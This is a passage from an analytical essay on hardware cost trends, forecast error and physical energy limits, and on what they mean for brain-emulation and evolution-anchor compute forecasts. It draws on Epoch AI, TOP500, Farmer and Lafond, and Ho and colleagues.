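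The H100's price is also a poor guide to the lowest possible price of arithmetic. The graphics chips that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in a footnote offered 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar in 2008, more than an H100 offers at 32-bit precision in comparable dollars. The H100's price also covers a large, fast memory, connections to other chips and the matrix circuits.

### The supercomputer formula and the first 10^18 FLOP/s

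For 2025, the supercomputer formula gives 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, and the H100 provides less than a third of that at every precision in the table. The average AI chip sold at the end of 2025 was newer and better value than the H100, but it still provided only 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s per 2007 dollar at 16-bit precision.

The earliest emulation date on this trend was therefore too early. The roadmap projected that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to run its spiking network, in 2019. Correcting the starting speed moves that date to 2026. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought less than a tenth of 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and far less at 32-bit.

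The roadmap was more accurate about when such a machine would exist at any price. If the fastest supercomputer's speed had grown tenfold every 3.7 years from Roadrunner's 10^15 FLOP/s, it would have reached 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first to reach that speed on the standard test, scoring 1.102 × 10^18 FLOP/s in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2019) had valued the contract at more than $600 million, including the development of new technology. China may have reached that speed earlier. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reported that, by many accounts, China already had two machines of this class running but had not submitted them to the ranking.

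The milestone came sooner at lower precision. Pilz and colleagues found that Colossus, with a peak of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, was over 50 times as fast as Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019. Summit's peak was therefore a little under 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the machine cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) reported that Frontier reached 6.86 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a mixed-precision test, six times its standard score.

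The price of these machines helps explain why the formula failed. *NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (Huotari, 2019) describes the purchase of the machine now called El Capitan, which scored 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). After adjusting for inflation, El Capitan offers about 350 times as much speed per dollar as Roadrunner did in 2008. This is a tenfold gain every 6.8 years, compared with the 6.4 years assumed in the commodity trend and 3.7 in the supercomputer trend. The result supports the suspicion that much of the fast growth before 2008 came from buying bigger machines, although contract prices are only a rough guide to what each machine cost.

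Growth at the top of the ranking has since slowed further. China's LineShine led the November 2026 list with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is only twice Frontier's score from four and a half years earlier. Of the 500 machines, 27 were new, the fewest in the list's history. But the ranking depends on voluntary submissions and misses many company clusters, such as Colossus. Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan has 22 percent of Colossus's speed for AI work.

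### How fast prices are falling now

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips customers bought grew 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. It divided the combined performance of each quarter's chips by the money spent on them. The 90 percent interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. From 2023 to mid-2024, it rose only 6 percent a year because most of the money went to the H100, whose price fell slowly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose share of spending rose from about 20 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later. One Blackwell chip, the GB300, gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100.

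A trend fitted to only one change of chip generation is unreliable. Performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, an average of about 40 percent a year. The fitted rate is higher, at 49 percent, because changes near the middle of the period affect a fitted line most, and the steep rise began then. Trade policy also affects average performance per dollar. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to meet American limits on exports to China. The H20 gave less than a third of an H100's performance per dollar, but buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025.

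Other measurements give quite different rates. In its earlier study of 470 GPU models, Epoch AI reported separate trends for several groups of chips and reviewed older estimates, including a 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal. The last column shows how long it would take to close a compute gap of 5 orders of magnitude at each rate.

| What the trend measures | Doubling time | Wait for a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
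| AI chips weighted by spending, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 29 years |
| Bergal, 16-bit with combined multiply-and-add | 1.8 years | 30 years |
| GPUs used in AI research, 2006 to 2021 | 2.1 years | 34 years |
| All GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.5 years | 41 years |
| Best-value GPU each month, 2006 to 2021 | 2.95 years | 49 years |
| Bergal, 16-bit | 3.0 years | 50 years |
| Bergal, 32-bit | 4.4 years | 73 years |

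Precision and the choice of chips account for much of the spread in the estimated rates. Bergal's three rates differ because chip designers have put much of their effort into low-precision arithmetic. Her fastest rate is also based on only nine chips. Epoch AI suspected that GPUs used in AI research seemed to improve faster partly because laboratories had started buying better ones. A trend weighted by spending has the same weakness, since it rises whenever buyers switch to chips that are better value, even if no chip has improved.

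Prices aren't always comparable either. Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays to have it made and Nvidia's chips at what they sell for. For a forecast of several decades, the 2.5-year doubling time is the safer choice, because it comes from 15 years of data and many generations of chips. The 1.7-year doubling time is better evidence about the next few years of AI hardware.

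### What it costs to make a chip

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to manufacture, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

| Part of a B200 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Packaging that joins the processors to the memory | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
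| Processors | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The processors, which do the arithmetic, account for only a seventh of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC charges $17,000 for a silicon wafer of this type, which has room for about 65 processors of 800 square millimetres. If 60 percent of them work, each working one costs about $440, and a B200 needs two. The wafer price also has to cover the cost of the factory, which is more than $20 billion for a new one that makes the most advanced chips. TSMC can recover that only by selling a very large number of wafers.

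Epoch AI found that memory's share of component costs in AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the processors' share stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Smaller transistors still make computing cheaper because they let each processor do more arithmetic. But a faster processor needs more memory to keep it busy, and memory has improved more slowly.

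AI chips are an expensive way to buy memory for an emulation that needs a lot of it and relatively little arithmetic. Three petabytes would cost about $45 million at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for the B200's memory, but $975 million if bought inside 37,500 H100s. A computer designed around memory could therefore be much cheaper, though designing it would cost money and its makers would want a profit.

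The largest part of a chip's price is the markup over its manufacturing cost. In 2025, an H100 sold for four times what it cost to make its more powerful successor. Across the industry, buyers spent roughly $196 billion on AI chips that year, while the components cost about $52 billion. Not all of the markup is profit, since it also covers research, software and sales. Nvidia also sells many of its chips inside larger systems, on which it probably earns less.

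Because margins are high, prices could fall even if chips stopped improving. If competition cut the price of AI chips to a quarter of its present level, performance per dollar would rise fourfold, equal to three and a half years of progress at the recent rate. Such a drop could happen only once, so it matters for a forecast of emulation costs in the 2030s but hardly affects one that covers a century.

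### What it costs to own and run a computer

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists the costs that the manufacturing estimates leave out, including networking, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power equipment, buildings and land. A rough budget for a machine like Colossus shows how much these add. The table assumes that the chips last four years, electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a building with its power and cooling equipment costs $10 million per megawatt and lasts 20 years. It also assumes that the machine draws 300 megawatts, Pilz and colleagues' estimate for Colossus.

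| Cost over four years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, at the 2024 price of $28,000 | $5.6 billion | 67% |
| Network and other hardware | $1.4 billion | 17% |
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | 9% |
| A fifth of the building's cost | $0.6 billion | 7% |

The total is $8.3 billion, excluding staff, repairs and interest. Forecasts that count only the price of chips therefore understate the cost by about a third. Progress at the recent rate would make up that difference in less than a year.

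Electricity will probably make up a growing share of the cost of computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers grows 34 percent a year, compared with 49 percent for performance per dollar. If both rates lasted and electricity prices stayed the same, then in about 21 years, four years of electricity would cost as much as the hardware. After that, further falls in chip prices would reduce the total cost less and less.

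The share of peak speed that a project achieves can matter more than any of these costs. Pilz and colleagues assume that AI training runs achieve 40 percent. At that rate, the machine in the table would perform about 10^28 FLOP over its life, or 1.2 × 10^18 per dollar. Frontier reached 69 percent of its peak on the standard test in 2022, but that test suits the hardware well. Xinhua reports that LineShine managed 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1 percent of its score on the standard test, on a benchmark that spends much more of its time fetching data from memory. A brain simulation also spends most of its time moving data, so each operation could cost tens of times more than it would at peak speed.

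A machine's useful life depends on how fast new chips improve. An old machine is worth running as long as its electricity and space cost less than the total cost of doing the same work on a new one. With the figures above, that holds for about five years. If progress slowed, owners would keep their machines longer and spread the purchase price over more work. Running the machine in the table for eight years instead of four would cut the cost of each operation by about 40 percent. Longer use would soften the effect of a slowdown for a few years but couldn't replace continued improvement.

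### Does demand make computing cheaper?

The forecasts extend price trends as if computing got cheaper simply because time passed. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubles, because manufacturers learn by producing. Under Wright's law, a technology stops getting cheaper if nobody buys it, whereas under the general form of Moore's law, the price falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of sales.

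In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these rules and four others using data on 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the early part of each technology's record, predicted the later costs and measured the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good.

The two rules were so close because the production of most technologies had itself grown exponentially. Suppose costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every year. Costs then also fall 20 percent a year, and nobody could tell from the data whether they depend on production or on time.

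The difference appears when growth stops. If output in this example levelled off, cumulative production would equal about two years of output. The next doubling would take two years, and the following ones four and then eight. Ten doublings, which reduce costs roughly tenfold, took ten years during the boom but would take about 2,000 years afterwards. Under Moore's law, the same cost reduction would still take ten years. Past data therefore give little indication of how computing prices would behave in a century when the market can no longer keep growing.

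Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that demand drove progress. In their data, the cheapest class of computers improved fastest, gaining tenfold every 4.3 years, while other classes took up to 7.1 years. They expected demand to keep growing because only about 15 percent of people owned a computer in 2008. They pointed out that scientists had already found uses for graphics chips developed for games. The same line of products now dominates AI, and spending on AI pays for chips that an emulation project might use.

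In the short run, though, demand can keep prices high. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, while performance per dollar hardly changed. Chipmakers that can sell everything they produce have little reason to cut prices, and new factories take years to build. Buyers benefit later, if chipmakers invest the profits in better designs and more capacity.

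### Cheaper computing and larger budgets

The fastest growth rates in computing combine lower prices with more spending, and only the first helps a project whose budget is fixed. Where both figures exist, they are easy to separate:

| What grew | Computing | Spending | Performance per dollar | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest ranked supercomputer, Roadrunner to El Capitan | 1,760-fold | 5-fold | 350-fold | 22% |
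| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year | 1.3-fold a year | 70% |
| AI chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to late 2025 | 40-fold | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 75% |

The performance per dollar of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every 2.5 years, the same rate that Epoch AI found for ordinary GPUs between 2006 and 2021. The AI boom has made very large computers common much sooner than falling prices alone would have. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Colossus had 200,000 chips 20 months earlier.

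The money comes mainly from a few companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists plans for 2026 that add up to as much as $740 billion: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These sums cover buildings and equipment of every kind. Even if the four had bought every AI chip sold in the world in 2025, chips would have made up less than half of their capital spending that year.

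By autumn 2026 the spending was straining the companies' finances. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses generated. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank of England warned that stress in one part of this financing could easily spread. An index of chip companies' shares fell by a quarter in October and November.

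Borrowing also raises the cost of computing. At 6 percent interest, a loan for the $7 billion of hardware in Colossus would cost $420 million in its first year, more than twice the machine's electricity bill. Higher interest rates make the same chips more expensive to own, even if their price stays the same.

Even without a financial crisis, the size of the world economy limits how far spending can grow. The investments planned for 2026 are about 80 percent higher than those of 2025 and equal roughly 0.6 percent of the world's annual output of about $115 trillion. Another nine years of growth at that pace would take them past the whole of world output. If they could somehow rise to 5 percent of it, they would grow about eightfold, or by 0.9 orders of magnitude, equivalent to five years of hardware progress at the recent rate. After that, budgets could grow only as fast as the economy. At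 3 percent a year, this would add 0.013 orders of magnitude annually, compared with 0.17 from better chips.

Power may limit the largest machines before money does. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $5.5 billion a year, far less than the hardware. But getting that much power to one place would be difficult, so Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training runs across several sites. An emulation would be harder to divide because its simulated neurons have to exchange signals at every time step.

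## Extrapolating over a century: forecast error and physical limits

The roadmap's commodity formula was still roughly right after 18 years, but several of the forecasts extend a price trend for a century. Over that period, errors in the trend build up, and computing may run into energy limits that cheaper chips can't remove.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a trend forecast should be. They described the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

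log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and K is the typical size of a shock. A forecaster who fits a line to past costs treats a bad year as a temporary departure, after which the cost returns to the line. In a random walk, next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster who has a record of m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead makes an error with a variance of about

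K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the yearly drift, an error that repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. The typical error grows with the square root of time at much shorter horizons and in proportion to time at much longer ones. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter to allow for this, and adding it nearly doubles the variance.

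Their transistor record has 37 yearly changes and a K of 0.24, or about 0.10 orders of magnitude. The table uses this K for computing whose performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. This is reasonable because K tends to rise with the speed of progress, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.23 for a technology improving at this rate. All the table's figures except the horizon are in orders of magnitude.

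| Horizon | Expected improvement | Standard error, 37 years of data | Standard error, 15 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 30 years | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 years | 12.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With the longer record, the standard errors equal about 4, 9 and 23 years of progress. A 95 percent range for the century runs from about 6.5 to 17.5 orders of magnitude. The statistical error of Epoch AI's fitted GPU trend would give a narrower range, from 11 to 13.4.

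Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with actual costs. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, each using six years of cost data. The errors grew about as the model predicts, though progress beyond 11 years tended to be slightly slower than forecast. The results hardly changed when they included horizons of up to 73 years, but this is weak evidence about computing, because only the data for American milk go back far enough to test forecasts beyond 34 years.

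They had also dropped 13 technologies whose costs showed no significant fall over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of those records couldn't have known which ones to drop, so real forecasts would probably do worse. Basing the forecast on production instead of time helps little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law, which uses production, and Moore's law, which uses time, usually err in the same direction by similar amounts.

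### When the trend itself changes

A century forecast with an error of 2.7 orders of magnitude would still be useful. However, the calculation assumes a constant drift, and the rate of progress in computing has changed over time. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, dated the wartime break in the trend to 1944, although the data can't distinguish that year from the years around it. Before the break, computing improved by about 3 percent a year, so a tenfold gain took 77 years. The cost of a computation then fell tenfold every 6.2 years between 1945 and 1980, and every 3.6 years after 1980.

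A forecaster in the mid-1940s who extended the old trend to the early 2000s would have predicted a gain of 0.8 orders of magnitude. With 60 years of data and the K typical of such a slow technology, Farmer and Lafond's model gives a standard error of about 0.3. In Nordhaus's data, the median cost of computing power fell by 11.3 orders of magnitude between the 1940s and 2000–2006, so the forecast would have missed by more than 30 standard errors.

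Extending the newest trend can fail too. *What Next?*, an essay on research goals for computing, identified three growth curves for performance per price, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years with the first electronic components, and one year from 1985. Extending the last curve would have predicted far faster progress than the 2.5-year doubling that Epoch AI measured for GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

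Farmer and Lafond argue that such breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to prevent useful forecasting. Their data include several of them, so the measured errors already reflect their effect. This is a fair answer for forecasts of 10 or 20 years, but they also mention that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less. Differences in the growth rate matter much more over a century. In Nordhaus's post-war data, growth was slowest from 1975 to 1985 and fastest in the decade that followed. Those two rates differ by only 2.3 orders of magnitude over ten years, but over a hundred years the slower would yield 9 orders and the faster 32.

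### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics provides some information about the next century that price records can't. Erasing a bit means resetting it to a known value, whatever it was before. This halves the number of states the memory could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the memory loses. Erasing a bit therefore releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

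Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns one, and when the output is 0 nobody can tell which of three inputs produced it. If every FLOP erased just one bit, the machines in the main forecasts would need the following power:

| Speed in FLOP/s | Project | Power | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | Human emulation, 2025 detailed model | 0.03 watts | a brain uses 20 watts |
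| 10^31 | Evolution, published minimum | 29 gigawatts | three times Pilz and colleagues' projection for the leading machine of 2030 |
| 10^34 | Evolution, corrected minimum | 29 terawatts | about eight times the world's electricity output |
| 10^44 | Evolution, top of the range | 3 × 10^23 watts | over a million times the sunlight reaching Earth |

The last three rows use Shulman and Bostrom's range for rerunning a billion years of evolution in one year. A slower run would need less power but the same total energy. A run at the top of the range would still need more than a thousand times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth, even if it were spread over a thousand years.

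Assuming that each operation erases only one bit greatly underestimates the energy needed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly 30 switch in each operation. Circuit size grows with the square of the precision, so a 16-bit operation would switch about 480. If each switching transistor erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the emulation would need 14 watts, and the corrected minimum for evolution would be about a tenth of the power in the sunlight reaching Earth.

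### How much better ordinary chips can get

Real chips use much more energy than this. Ho and colleagues estimated how far CMOS, the technology of nearly all current processors, could improve. They divided the energy of an operation into two main parts, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and current designs turn that energy into heat each time it switches. The energy needed to charge the wires depends on their length and number and on the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and calculated the result.

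Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. This equals about 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times what an H100 achieves. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Even at the central estimate, a 16-bit operation would use over a million times the energy of erasing one bit, so CMOS will stop improving far short of the limit in the table.

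The remaining room for efficiency gains may run out before the mid-2040s, well within the period that the more demanding emulation forecasts cover. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time for energy efficiency of 1.5 years before 2000 and 2.7 years afterwards. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that leading AI chips improve faster, doubling in efficiency every two years. At 40 percent a year, a 207-fold gain over the H100, released in 2022, would take 16 years, until 2038. At the 2.7-year doubling time, it would take 21 years, until 2043.

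Two newer works suggest less room for improvement or slower progress. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation. An H100 uses about 700 for a 16-bit operation, so only a sevenfold improvement would remain. The 100-femtojoule figure is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't state a precision and cites Ho and colleagues for it, whose central estimate works out at 3.4 femtojoules for 16 bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin chips do not clearly perform more operations per joule than its Blackwell chips, because power per chip rose from about 1 kilowatt to around 2. One chip generation is too little evidence to establish a slowdown.

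Because electricity costs money, the efficiency limit also limits price-performance. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 5.1 × 10^7 joules, which would power 1.5 × 10^22 16-bit operations at Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Today a dollar spent on chips yields about 8 × 10^18 operations over three years of continuous use. Even if chips were free, computing per dollar could therefore rise by only 3.3 orders of magnitude, which would take 27 years if it doubled every 2.5 years. Cotra's ceiling of 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP per dollar is 24 times higher than this limit. Reaching it would take cheaper electricity, lower precision or a different kind of computer.

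Ho and colleagues' estimate covers arithmetic and mostly leaves out main memory, which is a further difficulty for emulations. They list the energy currently needed to fetch one bit from memory as about 5 picojoules, seven times the energy of a whole 16-bit operation on an H100. The detailed model from 2025 could move 27 × 10^18 bytes a second, which at 5 picojoules per bit would draw about 1.1 gigawatts. Event-driven updating would reduce this power by moving less data, which saves more energy than better arithmetic circuits could.

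### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, and it clears intermediate results by running the steps backwards instead of erasing them. An adiabatic chip applies this by changing its voltages gradually, which lets it recover much of the energy that an ordinary chip turns into heat.

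Reversible computing could save energy well before hardware reaches the Landauer limit. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, switching in CMOS takes about a million times the Landauer energy. An adiabatic gate loses the full switching energy when it erases a bit, so avoiding the erasure saves that energy, not just the Landauer minimum.

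Reversible chips save energy by running more slowly. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Twice as many chips can then do the same work for half the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), cooler chips could also sit closer together, which would save space and materials. If the rule held indefinitely, each tenfold saving in power would take ten times as many chips. A machine for the corrected minimum of the evolution estimate would draw 3.4 × 10^19 watts at the CMOS limit. Reducing that to the world's present electricity output would take ten million times as many chips, which would be unaffordable unless chips also became vastly cheaper.

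Progress so far is modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. The energy efficiency of ordinary AI chips improves by that much in about a year.

In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) proposes a more radical design that computes by rotating the spins of single electrons. With the losses assumed for a demonstrated device, a gate would use about 100 times the Landauer energy at 4 kelvin. Including the energy to run an ideal refrigerator, it would use about 100 times the Landauer energy at room temperature, still thousands of times less than ordinary switching. Loss calculates that better devices could bring a gate below the Landauer energy, but nobody has built a large computer of this kind.

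### More researchers for every doubling

Progress may slow for economic reasons before it reaches any of these limits. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of the paper found that research productivity in semiconductors falls 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). If that decline continued, keeping density on trend would take twice as many researchers after 10 years, eight times as many after 30 and over a thousand times as many after a century. An industry can double its research staff in a decade, but no human population could supply a thousandfold increase.

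The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result to argue against the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself to far beyond human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked, where the easy catches come first and each later one takes longer. He concludes that rising research effort has kept Moore's law going but can't do so for much longer.

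The evidence concerns only density. Price-performance also improves in other ways, but these can reach limits too. For example, a designer can reduce numbers from 32 bits to 16 and then to 4, but not much further.

One reply is that AI systems could take over chip research. Thorstad sees "a sliver of truth" in this, because part of the difficulty for people is mastering a growing body of knowledge, which AI handles well. But he argues that the problem itself makes ideas harder to find, whoever works on it.

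That answer leaves room for much growth. Thorstad himself notes that declining productivity means a fixed amount of research achieves less, and AI could greatly increase the amount. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, research effort has to grow by about 7 percent a year to offset this decline. If AI researchers ran on chips that doubled in performance per dollar every 2.5 years, a fixed budget would buy 32 percent more of their work each year. The shortage of researchers is therefore a weak reason to expect a slowdown if AI can do all of the research, though it is a good reason if people do it.

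Other limits remain whether people or AI do the research. Thorstad lists mining materials, building factories and equipment, and generating and distributing energy. If AI made nine tenths of the work of developing a new chip instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, development would be only ten times faster. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models self-improving AI but still includes limits set by a facility's power, its data bandwidth and the energy needed to erase bits. More research could make reversible computers practical sooner. With ordinary chips, it would mainly mean reaching the efficiency limit sooner. If AI doubled the pace of progress, chips would reach Ho and colleagues' central estimate of that limit in eight years instead of 16.

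### Decades or a century

The next table combines the forecast error with the energy limit, starting from end-2025 prices and assuming a doubling every 2.5 years. The standard errors come from Farmer and Lafond's model with 37 years of data, so they don't account for changes in the trend. The power figures are for 16-bit arithmetic at Ho and colleagues' central estimate and exclude memory. The first two evolution rows assume a four-year run, and the last two assume a one-year run.

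| Project and hardware budget | Improvement needed, in orders of magnitude | Wait | Standard error | Power at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human emulation, 2025 detailed model, $1 billion | 0.7 | 6 years | 3 years | 48 kilowatts |
| Same emulation, $1 million | 3.7 | 31 years | 9 years | 48 kilowatts |
| Metabolome emulation, $5.4 billion | 5.9 | 49 years | 13 years | 34 gigawatts |
| Evolution anchor with Cotra's software savings, $1 billion | 8.4 | 70 years | 17 years | 27 terawatts |
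| Evolution anchor without savings, $1 billion | 13.4 | 111 years | 25 years | 3 × 10^18 watts |
| Evolution, corrected minimum, $1 billion | 14.1 | 117 years | 26 years | 3 × 10^19 watts |
| Evolution, top of the range, $1 billion | 24.1 | 200 years | 42 years | 3 × 10^29 watts |

Emulations built from the 2025 model need at most a few decades of growth, which ordinary chips could plausibly deliver, although the $1 million version is close to the limit. The 209,000 H100s it requires would use about $90 million of electricity a year today. A 207-fold gain in efficiency would reduce this to about $430,000 a year, nearly half the price of the hardware.

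A metabolome emulation also needs only decades of price improvement, but at the CMOS limit its electricity would cost about $21 billion a year. The date calculated from the roadmap's price formula doesn't account for that cost. The emulation needs a new kind of computer, or calculations that work at very low precision.

The literal evolution forecasts need about a century of growth or more, and waiting doesn't solve their energy problem. A machine with the energy efficiency of Ho and colleagues' central estimate, drawing 1 gigawatt for ten years, would perform about 10^32 FLOP. That is nine orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor, and cheaper chips wouldn't close the gap. With ordinary chips and that power supply, rerunning evolution is possible only if engineers can find a search that needs at least a billion times less computation than nature's.
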